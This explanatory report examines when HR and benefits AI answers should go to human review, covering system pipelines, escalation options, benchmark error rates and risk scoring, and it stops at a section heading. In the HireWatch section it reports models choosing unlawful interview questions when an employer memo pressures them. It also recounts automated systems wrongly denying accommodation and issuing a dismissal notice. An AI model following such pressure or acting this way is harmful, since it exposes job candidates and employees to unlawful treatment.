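# When AI answers to employment and benefits questions should go to a human reviewer

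## What can an HR or benefits assistant do with a risky question?

An HR or benefits assistant is an AI system that answers questions about work and entitlements, such as how many days of holiday remain, which health plan covers a child, whether an illness qualifies for leave, or where to report a supervisor who harasses people. It uses a large language model, a program that generates text and can produce a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. A wrong answer hardly matters for most questions, but for a few it can lead to someone losing a job or an income and to a lawsuit against the organisation. Whoever runs the assistant therefore has to decide in advance how it should handle these questions. It can show its answer, show it with a warning, withhold it, or pass the matter to a person.

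Large employers run such systems for their own staff. IBM's assistant, AskHR, handles over 2.1 million employee conversations a year, according to IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI*, and human advisers handle the more complex cases. Managers also use AskHR, for example to start a transfer or change someone's pay. Their questions usually concern an employee who is not in the conversation and cannot correct the facts.

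Benefits advisers have their own tools. Citizens Advice, a British charity network, built one called Caddy with a government AI team. Caddy drafts answers for advisers, who then speak to the client, so the client never types into it. The public can type questions directly into GOV.UK Chat, which the British government opened to all users of its app in 2026. Benefits are among the subjects they ask about most, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). American employment law does not apply to these two services, but their builders have described how they work in useful detail.

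### A pregnant worker just short of twelve months

DMEC's *Man Versus Machine* (2026), a handout from an American conference on leave and disability management, presents commercial chatbots' replies to the kinds of questions that employees and managers ask. Panellists from two insurers and a software firm collected the replies. One question is a good test case. A pregnant employee had planned to complete a year at her company before the birth to qualify for maternity leave. Her doctor has now ordered bedrest for preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy, and may have to induce labour early. She will fall just short of 12 months' service. She asks, "Can I still get my maternity leave or will I be fired?"

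Several bodies of law bear on her question. The Family and Medical Leave Act (FMLA) gives eligible employees up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year for reasons such as serious illness or a birth, and requires the employer to hold their job or an equivalent one. To be eligible, an employee must have been with the employer for 12 months, have worked 1,250 hours in the past year, and work at a site where the employer has at least 50 people within 75 miles. She has this rule in mind, and she is right to worry about it.

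The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act (PWFA) may also apply. It requires employers with 15 or more staff to make reasonable accommodation for a worker's limitations from pregnancy and related conditions, unless this would cause undue hardship. It sets no minimum length of service, and time off can count as an accommodation. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) imposes a similar duty towards workers with disabilities, which can include serious complications of pregnancy.

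Her fear of dismissal is relevant to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex (including pregnancy) or national origin. If she has short-term disability cover, her question about income may fall under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), which governs most private employers' benefit plans and requires the people who run them to act prudently and solely in the members' interest. State leave law may also apply. If anyone at the company reads her message, the company also learns of a medical condition and a need for time off, which may start legal deadlines regardless of what the assistant answers.

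Google's Gemini covered many of these points in the reply that DMEC printed. It discussed the FMLA threshold, the PWFA, disability insurance and the employer's discretion to make exceptions to its own policy, then told her to get a doctor's note and suggested wording for approaching HR. Accuracy aside, Gemini wrote the reply without her hire date, her state, the size of her employer or the company handbook, all of which an employer's own assistant could have had.

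### Stating a rule, applying it, making a decision

Her message mixes different kinds of requests, and much of the argument over human review depends on distinguishing them. "How long must someone work here before taking FMLA leave?" has the same answer for everybody, so an assistant that answers it is stating a rule. To answer "Do I qualify?", the assistant must apply the rule to one person, which takes facts about that person and some judgement about which rules apply. The answer to "Will I be fired?" depends on a decision that someone at the company hasn't made yet, as does the answer to any request to approve the leave.

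GOV.UK Chat is meant to explain the rules without applying them to a user's case. The Government Digital Service says the service does not attempt to give advice. In its October 2025 transparency record for the test version, DSIT, the British science and technology department, wrote, "No decisions are made or assisted by the tool." Avoiding decisions is easier than avoiding advice. DSIT also describes the answers as personalised, and a user who describes her circumstances and gets back only the guidance that fits them has received something close to an application of the rule.

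Employers' assistants go further by automating tasks. IBM says AskHR automates some 80, including vacation requests and job verification letters. Probably nobody wants a human to review a routine verification letter. But the same chat window accepts the pregnant worker's message, and she can't tell from its appearance that it is better suited to the letter than to her message.

The DMEC handout also has questions from the management side, and Microsoft's Copilot answered two of them. In one, a manager has seen an employee around town on days when she was on approved intermittent leave (leave taken in separate blocks) and wants to deny the absences. Copilot applied the law to the case and answered that a sighting in public is not enough, but that the manager may ask for a new medical certification. In the other, a company with a strict policy of no leave before 12 months asks whether it may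 dismiss an employee who insists. Copilot declined to give legal advice, set out general principles, and left the manager to work out whether the law protected the leave. That manager could be the pregnant worker's own. A manager who asks such a question will soon make a decision, and the employee it affects never sees the answer.

### What happens between the question and the reply

After she presses "send," the software goes through a series of steps before a reply appears, and a person can intervene at several of them.

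Some systems first screen questions for personal data. According to DSIT, GOV.UK Chat rejects any question that contains a pattern such as a phone number, email address or card number. The worker's message would pass this screen because a diagnosis doesn't match such a pattern. An employer's assistant also normally knows who is asking, even if the message contains no identifying details.

The assistant next classifies the message. IBM uses language models to assign each message to a domain such as benefits or payroll. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes a router that separates greetings, requests for advice and questions that published guidance can answer. A model then picks a response strategy from a fixed set. Products for employers often add a test for sensitive subjects, and the choice of product can determine what happens to a question on one of them.

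ServiceNow, whose software many HR departments use to track requests, supplies eight ready-made filters for sensitive topics. ServiceNow's *Sensitivity detection filters mapping* links both "Employee Health Concerns" and "Termination disputes & Layoff Concerns" to a request for accommodation, which suits the pregnant worker well. But it links the filter for an employee's personal issues to a misconduct report. If a classifier put her message under that filter, the assistant would offer to open the wrong kind of case unless the employer had changed the default. Microsoft's Employee Self-Service agent has a sensitive-topics rule that is off by default. Microsoft intends the rule to trigger only on explicit terms such as harassment, discrimination or retaliation, and never on routine benefits inquiries. Her message contains none of those terms, so even with the rule on, the agent would probably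 treat it as an ordinary question about leave.

The system then retrieves text to answer from. According to DSIT, GOV.UK Chat searches roughly 700,000 passages cut from about 100,000 pages, matching by meaning rather than exact wording. An employer's assistant searches the handbook and plan documents. This step deserves more suspicion than it gets, because a draft can follow its source faithfully and still mislead her. If the search returns the maternity leave policy, with its 12-month condition, but misses the accommodation procedure, the model will have only half the relevant rules.

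The model drafts an answer from these passages. When the guidance covers only part of a question, the Government Digital Service's GOV.UK Chat gives a partial answer and points to the nearest relevant page. It can also ask a clarifying question. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that the team added this feature after a pilot in which some users got no answer because of how they had phrased their questions. An obvious question for the pregnant worker would be "When did you start?", but by asking it the assistant would move from stating the rule to applying it.

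The last step is a check on the draft. In GOV.UK Chat, according to DSIT, another language model checks the draft for advice, unsuitable tone and poor quality, and the system sends the answer only if it passes. No person has read the question or the answer by this point. The whole process takes 10.7 seconds on average, according to the Government Digital Service.

### Display, disclaim, block, escalate

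Displaying an answer means showing it to the person who asked, with nothing added. The pregnant worker would get something like Gemini's reply in seconds, perhaps better fitted to her employer's policies. She might be reassured or might give up on leave. Either way, she would act on the text alone.

An approved answer is a variant of display in which the assistant shows, word for word, a text that people wrote and cleared in advance, instead of anything the model generates. Microsoft provides a template for this, also off by default, which marks the text with an "Official Answer" badge. An HR department could prepare a paragraph for employees who ask about leave before they have worked there for 12 months, explaining that FMLA is not the only route and how to request an accommodation. Each worker would still have to work out how the paragraph applies to her own situation.

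The assistant can disclaim, which means showing the answer with a warning that it may be wrong or is not advice. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) has the heading "Double-check your answers", and the service puts links to its sources beside each reply. Microsoft lets an employer add a line such as "Check sources for accuracy" beneath responses, though the field is blank by default. The worker would see the same answer as before, plus an instruction to verify it. If she then checked the handbook, she might well find the 12-month rule that frightened her.

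Blocking means withholding the answer and showing a refusal or a fixed message. The starter text in Microsoft's sensitive-topics rule recommends consulting a professional, adds "Please contact a representative for further support", and ends the conversation. If an employer widened the rule to cover medical leave, the pregnant worker would see this message and learn nothing about her rights. Even if the message named someone to call, she would have to contact that person herself, and nobody in HR would know she had asked unless she followed up.

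Escalating means passing the question, or the drafted answer, to a person who can reply, correct or approve. It takes several forms, which feel quite different to the asker. In live chat, a human adviser takes over the conversation. Microsoft lets support staff for its own workforce read what the employee has already typed, but the handoff template it gives customers passes no context along, so the worker might have to explain her preeclampsia twice.

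When its filters are active, ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian* stops the model from answering a sensitive question and offers the employee a live agent or an HR case, which puts the question in a queue for a later reply. The employee can decline by selecting "Proceed, not sensitive", so someone who wants a quick answer, or would rather HR didn't know yet, can return to the AI assistant.

Opening a case does not guarantee that a person will read it, either. ServiceNow's *Using agentic workflows in Now Assist for HRSD* describes an optional workflow in which AI sorts HR cases by how critical they are, answers the noncritical ones and leaves the critical ones to staff. According to *Getting Started FAQ*, by ServiceNow employee amrithaanayak, the AI sorts cases by urgency, sensitivity and keywords, following instructions that each employer can rewrite. ServiceNow keeps employee-relations cases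 out of these workflows. But if the worker's message went in as a general leave inquiry and the software judged it noncritical, AI would answer it even though she had opened a case.

In review before release, the assistant drafts an answer and a person approves it before the asker sees it. Caddy is the clearest example. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the process: an adviser enters a client's question, Caddy drafts a reply from trusted sources, and a supervisor edits the draft, then approves or rejects it with a thumbs up or down. This took about four minutes in an early trial, according to *Caddy*, a government summary. In 2025 the Citizens Advice team was considering ways to relax the supervision requirement, including letting experienced advisers approve answers themselves in low-risk cases and creating a bank of vetted answers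 that would need no supervisor. The team may have relaxed it since. Macleod and Austin's *Seeing the System*, a study of Caddy, describes supervisors reviewing "exceptions" while advisers authorise outputs, though this may refer to AI-supported advice in general. It also insists that reviewers need to see the sources and their dates and must have the power to reject a draft. Otherwise, they have responsibility without control. For the pregnant worker, review before release would mean a short wait for a single answer that someone in HR had read with her hire date in front of them.

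In review after release, people check some or all answers once the askers have them. The Government Digital Service reports that automated monitoring of GOV.UK Chat flags possible problems for staff to look at. The worker would notice no difference unless a correction arrived, and by then she might have resigned or stopped asking. This kind of review protects the next person with the same question better than it protects her. It is currently the only human check that GOV.UK Chat has. Some pilot users wanted an adviser who could see their records, which the Government Digital Service could not yet offer, though it is working on a handover to departments' support staff.

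An organisation can let the assistant handle each part of a message differently. The assistant could show the worker an approved paragraph on the routes to taking leave and, in the same reply, open an accommodation case for the part that depends on her circumstances. This only works if the software detects that her sentence contains more than one request.

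## How often are AI answers on employment and benefits wrong?

Employers rarely publish error rates for their AI assistants, so the pregnant worker can't find out how often her employer's is wrong. Microsoft, for example, had HR staff rate its agent's answers by hand until they were satisfied with them, but its account gives no scores. The published figures come mostly from government services, public benefits and legal research, and range from about one wrong answer in ten to about four in ten. These figures don't all measure the same thing, and some tests mark an answer down for omitting a detail the asker may not have needed.

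### GOV.UK Chat: from 76% to 90%

GOV.UK Chat resembles an employer's assistant more closely than most systems with published results, because real users ask it about their own affairs and it answers only from its owner's documents. In two public pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it roughly 26,000 questions. The Government Digital Service reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics, and attributes the improvement to the work of its data scientists and to better underlying models.

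Subject experts and automated tools, including a language model, evaluated the answers together. The Government Digital Service assesses, among other things, whether an answer keeps to the pages the system retrieved, whether its facts match GOV.UK, and whether it includes every necessary detail. To count as accurate, an answer must meet all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Staff scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers by hand in the first pilot and reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions in the second.

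This is a strict standard, and many of the remaining errors are answers that cover only part of a question. These omissions are often harmless, but the 90% figure does not separate them from serious ones, such as telling the pregnant worker about the 12-month rule but not the PWFA.

The Government Digital Service gives no separate accuracy figure for benefits questions. The assessors compared answers with official guidance rather than the law behind it, so they could have marked an answer accurate even if it repeated a mistake in the guidance. The system also answers only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer.

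The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British tax organisation, tested the GOV.UK chatbot after its launch in May 2026. According to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the group found it helpful for pointing people to the right page but thought its accuracy "may still be limited". The group looked at tax, which may be harder than the average GOV.UK topic.

### Food benefits, unemployment insurance and labour law

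American food benefits are a harder test. States, or in some cases counties, run the federal Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), so income limits and work requirements depend on where a person lives. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) scores models on 230 SNAP questions, each with roughly seven criteria for a good answer that SNAP experts validated. One AI model plays the client and another grades the conversation. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored highest of 50 models, at 76.9%.

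The score is the share of points that the model met, so Claude Opus 5 missed one or two points per question on average. This does not mean that 23% of its answers were wrong, because some points matter far more than others. For a question about how long leftover benefits stay on a Missouri card, the list of points includes both the rule that determines when the state takes the money back and a warning that large balances attract thieves. Vals AI blurred the distinction between missed points and wrong answers in June, when it wrote that people using current AI systems get incorrect answers nearly 30% of the time. The leading model had met 71.7% of the points.

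The AI grader makes mistakes too. It agreed with human experts on 80.6% of the 124 points they compared. When they disagreed, the grader was harsher about twice as often as the experts were, so the true scores may be somewhat higher.

Vals AI also tested the models with and without web search and the chance to ask the client follow-up questions. With neither, they met 28.2% of the points on average. Web search raised this to 32.7%, follow-up questions raised it to 52.7%, and both together raised it to 58.4%. Follow-up questions probably help because eligibility depends on facts that people leave out of their first message. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, since follow-up questions added only about 7 points in the benchmark's first version.

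High-scoring answers can also be slow. Claude Opus 5 took about 30 minutes per question, whereas GOV.UK Chat answers in seconds. An employer that wants quick replies may have to accept a lower score than the leaderboard suggests.

Models are getting better at such questions. Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* tracks one question, whether someone with $10,000 in the bank can get SNAP, across about 45 models. One question is enough to show a trend but not to estimate an error rate. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), the Open Data Institute tested 11 models on more than 22,000 questions generated from GOV.UK pages. It found high variance with "long tails", meaning that a model with a respectable average still gave some answers that were much worse.

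Lawyers' research tools have trouble with state law as well. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. A typical question was whether a state may deduct food-benefit debts from unemployment payments. Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%. STARA, which some of the authors helped build, scored 83%.

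The answer key, a survey by attorneys at the US Department of Labor, also had errors. STARA appeared to have wrongly reported 181 provisions, but the researchers found that 135 of them existed and the attorneys had missed them. Correcting for this raised STARA's score to 92%. That figure is not directly comparable with the commercial tools' scores, because the researchers did not fully correct those in the same way. Still, on three questions where they checked all the tools' apparent false positives, only 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 were right. An HR reviewer who checks an assistant's draft against such a tool, or even an official summary, may therefore reject a correct answer or approve a wrong one.

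Fewer tests cover employment law itself. In *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026), the best general-purpose model scored 0.61 across 12 kinds of task, and a model trained on Chinese labour law scored 0.68. These scores combine very different tasks under another country's law, so they are weak evidence of how often an American employee would get a wrong answer.

People also make many mistakes in this field. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect and that error rates in the Department of Labor's workers' compensation system are between 20% and 40%. Those figures concern official decisions rather than answers to questions, but they suggest that an organisation should measure its human advisers' error rate before assuming they would do better than the assistant.

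### Two answers checked against the law

DMEC's February 2026 handout has two useful examples of what a wrong answer looks like to the person who receives it, which test scores don't show. In the first, someone in New York asks whether they can take paid family leave to care for their boyfriend, who is having surgery.

ChatGPT replied that a boyfriend "generally does not count", but it listed domestic partners among the relatives who do and correctly noted that couples need not register. New York's Workers' Compensation Law covers domestic partners, and a couple can qualify by depending on each other for support. Evidence can include a shared home, shared finances and the length of the relationship. ChatGPT had the basic rule right, but it also said that the couple must be "legally recognized" as domestic partners, which sounds like a formal status, and it never explained what makes a boyfriend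 a domestic partner. Someone who had lived with a boyfriend for six years and shared the bills could easily conclude that they had no claim. ChatGPT could have avoided this by asking whether the two lived together.

In the second example, the pregnant worker's question, Gemini's answer was that the FMLA would not require the company to hold her job if she was even one day short of 12 months when she stopped working. That is true of the first days of her absence but misleading about the rest. Under the FMLA regulations, an employee can reach the 12-month mark while on another kind of leave, and the rest of a qualifying absence then counts as FMLA leave. If the company gives her a few weeks off as an accommodation under the PWFA and she remains an employee, the FMLA can protect her from her anniversary onwards, provided she meets its other conditions. The answer also suggested using holiday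 or sick days to "bridge the gap" to the anniversary, which is good advice but contradicts its earlier statement about the FMLA.

Other parts of Gemini's answer were too optimistic. According to the answer, the company could not fire her for needing leave unless it proved that the leave would "ruin their business". Under the PWFA, the employer has to show significant difficulty or expense, which is easier to prove. The answer also described her as likely to qualify for short-term disability insurance, with no information about whether she had any.

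Overall, the reply would probably have helped her, but someone in HR with her records could have corrected the errors. DMEC's panellists chose these examples to show what chatbots can and cannot do, so the examples don't indicate how often such errors occur.

### When the employer's policy conflicts with the law

An employer's assistant also works from the employer's policies, some of which may be unlawful. For example, the company in DMEC's handout has a strict 12-month policy, and Copilot answered that the policy could not override legally protected leave. Other models are less reliable when an employer's wishes conflict with the law.

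American law limits what employers may ask in job interviews. In *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) tested how often AI models choose unlawful questions. They collected 150 lawful questions and 50 unlawful ones, such as "Are you pregnant?" and "Do you have a heart condition?" Nine attorneys reviewed the labels and agreed with 97.7% of the lawful ones and 86.7% of the unlawful ones. Eighteen models then played a hiring manager at a company with 50 employees, and each chose 25 of the 200 questions. If a model chose at random, a quarter of its questions would be unlawful on average.

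The researchers gave the models seven levels of context. The first three described the job: its title, then its duties, then its working conditions, such as standing for eight to ten hours. At these levels, no model chose unlawful questions more than 6.6% of the time. Each of the other four levels added a memo to the job description:

- A hiring manager asks the model to find out about candidates' home life and health.
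- A senior manager acknowledges the hiring guidelines but wants an assessment of "the whole candidate".
- A company policy requires an assessment of certain personal matters.
- An insurer demands that candidates have no pre-existing conditions.

All four increased the share of unlawful questions, and the last two had the largest effect, pushing the worst models above 40%. None of the questions Gemini 2.5 Pro chose were unlawful when it was given only the job's duties, but 63.4% were when it had the policy memo. That is far more than random picking would produce, so Gemini was evidently choosing questions to fit the policy.

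Newer models generally did better. With the insurer's memo, the unlawful share among OpenAI's models fell from 41.7% for GPT-4o-mini to 28.6% for GPT-4.1-mini, 2.9% for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.6% for GPT-5.4. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 stayed close to zero throughout. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better. More reasoning did not reliably help. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was allowed to reason briefly before choosing, its unlawful share under the policy memo rose to 80%.

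Instructions to obey the law substantially reduced violations under pressure. A short general reminder cut the unlawful share by a median of 5.7 percentage points under the policy memo, and a longer one that named the relevant laws cut it by 10.6. Adding extracts from those laws helped little more. Nghiem and colleagues suggest that the models may already have the relevant legal information but need an instruction to apply it. Such an instruction is easy for an employer to add and worth including, but it did not eliminate violations.

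HR professionals were susceptible to the same pressure. The researchers recruited people with hiring experience online and gave them the same task. When they knew only the job's duties, 1.2% of their choices were unlawful. This rose to 11.6% with the policy memo, and a reminder of the law brought it down to 1.9%. With the policy memo, nine of the 18 models made unlawful choices more often than the professionals did, and six of those exceeded 20%. The researchers excluded about half of the participants for failing an attention check, which left only 36 to 41 people in each of these three groups. The result still matters for human review because an HR reviewer works under the same company policy as the assistant and may defer to it too.

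These percentages come from a test in which models only had to pick interview questions from a list, each either lawful or unlawful, so they are not error rates for answers to employees. The test involved no employee's circumstances and no state law. To answer the pregnant worker's question, a model has to work out which laws apply to her and explain them, and a model that chose every interview question correctly could still omit the PWFA.

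The influence of the employer's text probably does carry over, since an assistant that retrieves a handbook page treats it as authoritative, much as the models treated the policy memo. In a small follow-up that supports this, the researchers asked four models to write interview questions instead of choosing them. For three models, 6% to 11% of the questions were unlawful when the prompt included the policy memo, compared with about 1% or less without it. The fourth, Sonnet 4.6, usually refused to write any and pointed out the legal problem. AI models graded these questions, so the rates are less certain than those in the main experiment.

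### Where errors gather

Wrong answers are more common on some topics than others, and location is one of the main causes. When Microsoft (2026) extended its employee agent to 21 countries in northern Europe, it found that the agent sometimes used policies for the United States or another unrelated country if it had no local document. Microsoft fixed the problem mainly by labelling documents by country, so that the agent would retrieve the right ones, and by filling gaps in the local material.

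Missing documents may matter more than complicated rules. In Vals AI's tests, the median score was 59.9% for states that run SNAP themselves and 57.9% for those that leave it to counties or districts, so an extra layer of local government made little difference. The models had more trouble when the answer depended on unpublished office procedures. In the Missouri example, the model found two possible rules for when leftover benefits expire but could not determine which one the state used. Its answer included this uncertainty and advice to plan for the stricter rule, which was the one Missouri used. An employer can give its assistant internal procedures that a public chatbot would not find, but somebody has to write them down and keep them current.

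Errors also occur near eligibility limits, where a small mistake in the facts changes the answer. In *AI and Absences*, a 2025 episode of the law firm Seyfarth's podcast, DMEC's chief executive Bryon Bass described a safeguard from his work with companies that administer leave for employers. If an employee's recorded hours were within 80 of the FMLA's 1,250-hour threshold, the administrators contacted the employer before deciding, because their data might not include the latest payroll period. Software that only compares the recorded hours with the threshold will refuse some people who have worked enough. The answer to the pregnant worker's question similarly depends on exact dates.

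Bass also passed on three incidents that DMEC's members and partners had reported:

- An employer's AI tool automatically refused to extend an accommodation past a 12-week limit, although the ADA may have required an extension. The employer faced a legal challenge and had to rewrite its policy.
- A chatbot sent a dismissal notice to someone on approved intermittent leave, after faulty badge swipes made the absences look excessive.
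- An automated system flagged an employee for fraud for attending medical appointments during approved leave, which set off an internal investigation.

These anecdotes are second-hand, without names or dates, and they can't show how common such failures are. They also involve systems that acted rather than just answering a question. In each case, though, the software applied a limit or a pattern without accounting for a legal right or an approval that should have changed the result. An assistant that only answers questions can make the same mistake, but a person still has a chance to notice it before anything happens.

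Outdated rules are another source of error, because they can remain in a state's legal code long after they stop applying to new claims. Afane and colleagues found that STARA's description of how Michigan calculates weekly unemployment benefits relied on a rule for benefit years that began before October 2000. For Indiana, STARA cited a method that applied only to claims from before July 2012, though it labeled that method as historical. Recent rule changes can also cause errors. In Vals AI's tests, models did worse than average on new SNAP rules for immigrants but comparatively well on new exceptions to the work requirements, which had attracted more public discussion.

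The Government Digital Service tries to prevent such errors by filtering and ranking pages so that GOV.UK Chat draws on current ones. Employers need to do the same with their handbooks. The US Pregnant Workers Fairness Act took effect in June 2023, so a maternity policy last updated before then may not mention it.

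## How are questions sorted into risk levels?

Errors cluster around certain topics and limits, so an employer doesn't need a person to check every answer. Instead, the software can assign each question a risk level that determines how the assistant responds. It has to do this within seconds, often from a single sentence written by someone who is upset or in a hurry.

Some published schemes rate whole systems rather than individual questions. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores AI systems on 12 dimensions, including how much they remember and how sensitive their data is. A typical assistant that answers from company documents averages 1.17 and counts as medium risk. If it also remembers users between sessions and handles regulated data, it counts as high risk, and many HR assistants probably fit that description. This rating can help an employer decide how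 much testing to do before launch. But it doesn't distinguish a request for a holiday balance from the pregnant worker's message, which reach the same system and need different treatment.

### What makes a question risky

Most products first sort questions by subject. Questions about medical leave, disability, harassment or dismissal carry more risk than questions about parking. But subject is a crude guide. "My supervisor won't stop texting me at night" doesn't mention harassment, yet it is much more serious than "Where is the harassment policy?", which is a request for a document. Wrong answers to some routine-looking questions can also have serious consequences. A new parent who is told there is no rush to add the baby to the health plan may miss an enrolment window that often lasts only 30 days.

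The kind of request matters as much as its subject. Stating how long someone must work before taking FMLA leave carries little risk, even though medical leave is a sensitive subject, because HR can check that answer once for everybody. Applying the rule to one person is riskier. People should make the decisions, at least when they go against the employee. Bryon Bass of DMEC argued on Seyfarth's podcast that no system should deny leave "without a human looking at it". He was talking about software that processes leave requests, but an assistant that tells an employee she doesn't qualify can have the same effect as a denial if she then never applies.

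Risk also depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and whether anyone could undo it. If the assistant gets a holiday balance wrong, the payroll system will show the right one when the employee books time off, but an employee who resigns because of a wrong answer may not get the job back. A mistaken "no" is especially hard to correct because the employee drops the matter and HR never receives a form. HR usually discovers a mistaken "yes" when it processes the request, though by then the employee may have missed a week of work without protection. It would therefore be reasonable to escalate draft "no" answers more readily than "yes" answers. The software can only do this after drafting the answer, so a question's risk level may have to change partway through.

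The same question can belong at a different risk level depending on who asks it. An employee who asks "Can someone be dismissed while on medical leave?" is probably worried about their own job, while a manager who asks may be planning a dismissal. The manager's question should get the higher level because the person at risk isn't there to correct the facts. But the assistant may not know who is asking. Microsoft acknowledges that its Employee Self-Service agent can't consistently apply profile data such as role and location. It suggests including those details in the question, which a manager in a hurry is unlikely to do.

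The last criterion is how close the person is to an eligibility limit, which is almost impossible to tell from the wording of a question. Someone with 1,900 hours and someone with 1,240 could both ask, "Do I qualify for FMLA leave?" To catch the close cases, leave administrators use the 80-hour check Bass described, which covers anyone within 80 hours of the 1,250-hour threshold on either side. Eighty hours is two weeks of full-time work, normally as much as one missing payroll period would leave uncounted.

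Suppose the records show 1,190 hours, which is 60 short. If the latest pay period is missing and the employee worked full time, she has 1,270 hours and meets the requirement. The recorded total can also be too high, because only hours actually worked count. A total of 1,290 that includes 60 hours of paid holiday should be 1,230.

Other employers should use the same reasoning to work out their own margin. One that pays monthly would need about 170 hours. For the 12-month condition, the uncertainty is in the date leave begins, which can change, as the pregnant worker's did. If the assistant flagged any leave question from someone whose anniversary was within, say, two months of the expected start, it would flag hers however she worded it. Bass did not report how many wrong refusals the 80-hour check prevented, but the check adds little work because it affects only the few people near the limit.

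It is safer to let the highest score on any of these criteria set the risk level than to average the scores, because an average could hide one very high score among several low ones. It is also safer to treat any level that a law or contract requires as a minimum.

### Doubtful answers and messages that need a person

A question may need a human reviewer because the AI's answer could be wrong, or because the message calls for a person even if the answer is right.

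The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for how people and AI agents work together, gives an invented example of a doubtful answer. An employee asks an HR assistant whether parental leave covers adoption, and the policy is unclear. The assistant sends the HR team a question with three possible replies: treat adoption the same as birth, treat it differently, or decide case by case. If nobody replies by a deadline, the assistant uses "case by case". In the example, someone in HR picks "the same" in thirty seconds. HR only has to supply a missing fact, and if the organisation records the reply, the next employee who asks won't need HR.

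Someone needs to read a harassment report even when the assistant can easily answer the question in it. If an employee writes "My manager keeps commenting on my body, where do I report it?", the assistant can name the right office, but the employee may need help and the employer may now have legal duties. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) looks for messages of this kind in its post. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes software that lists letters with possible signs of self-harm, domestic abuse or drug and alcohol misuse. A person then opens the original letter and decides whether to intervene. The software doesn't draft a reply, so there is no answer to check for accuracy.

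A confidence score estimates how likely an answer is to be right. An employer can set a confidence threshold and escalate every answer that scores below it. This helps with doubtful answers if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that answers with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. It wouldn't catch the harassment report, where the assistant might name the right office with 99% confidence. A stricter threshold wouldn't help either, because any threshold that lets routine answers through would let this one through too. The assistant needs a separate check on the message itself, and a high confidence score shouldn't override that check.

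The right response also depends on why the question needs a reviewer. If the answer is doubtful, it should wait until a reviewer has approved it. If the message itself needs a person's attention, there is usually no reason to withhold a correct answer, so the assistant can show the employee the reporting contacts and open a case at the same time. Both reasons apply to the pregnant worker's message, since a draft could easily omit the PWFA and she has disclosed a serious medical condition.

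### How software recognises a sensitive message

The simplest method is a list of keywords. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), which is about searching a central bank's notes of its talks with companies, describes this method's strengths and weaknesses. Anyone can see why a keyword list flagged a text, but the list misses some texts because it is never complete and wrongly flags others because it ignores meaning. The researchers compared a keyword list and a language model with the majority view of three human experts. Both were highly accurate, but the model was better at avoiding false alarms.

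Keywords would probably do worse in an HR chat, because bank staff write notes in professional vocabulary, whereas employees often describe what happened without using the legal term. Human experts also disagree about such labels, and one missed 9% of the paragraphs that the majority had assigned to a topic, so perfect detection isn't a realistic standard for software either.

A more refined version gives each word or phrase a weight. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes such a system for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people. Claimants message their case managers through an online journal, and the software searches each message for phrases that may indicate a risk of harm. It combines their weights into a probability and flags the message if the probability passes a threshold. DWP considered large language models for this task but wasn't using any when it published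 the record in October 2025.

The second method compares a message with sample phrases. A program converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The filter is triggered if the message is close enough to a sample, and administrators can adjust how close it must be. According to ServiceNow's *Add semantic filtering and error handling for sensitive information* (2024), which covers an earlier release, a lower value makes the filter more sensitive. ServiceNow tells administrators to experiment with the setting.

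This method catches wordings that nobody put on a list, but it depends heavily on the samples. Ashley Snyder, a ServiceNow employee, gives the example that a filter whose only sample is "reset password" may not recognise "unlock my account". Matching by similarity can also group topics that should be kept separate. In *Enhancing Bot Sensitivity for Emotionally Distinct Topics* (2025), a user of the Moveworks assistant reports that it offers maternity articles to people who mention the "Pregnancy Loss Policy". The report doesn't give the cause, but texts on the two subjects share much of their vocabulary, so matching by similarity could easily confuse them.

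The third method is to have a language model read the message and choose a category, as GOV.UK Chat's router does. A model can follow an instruction such as "flag anyone who describes a health problem that affects their work", which is hard to express in keywords or samples. But it may infer too much. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), which compares language models with similarity methods, finds cases where the model inferred an intention that didn't match the labelling conventions. Labelled examples help the similarity method make fine distinctions, such as between closely related types of bank enquiry. Employers need similarly fine distinctions to separate leave requests from accommodation requests.

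Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, tested models as classifiers for a real company's HR application. Each model had to decide whether to accept a message as an HR request or stop it, for example because it contained personal data or tried to manipulate the software. GPT-4o was right on 73% of 100 test inputs, which is a poor result with only two categories. Two much smaller models, of the kind that companies use for speed, scored 66% and 40%. GPT-4o is now old, and current models would probably do better. The test also included deliberate attacks and didn't measure whether the models could recognise a sensitive question, so it shows only that an employer shouldn't assume a model will sort questions well.

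The methods also work together. A keyword list can guarantee that the word "harassment" triggers a flag, while a model looks for descriptions of harassment that don't use the word. The combination misses less than either method alone but raises more false alarms.

### ServiceNow's eight filters

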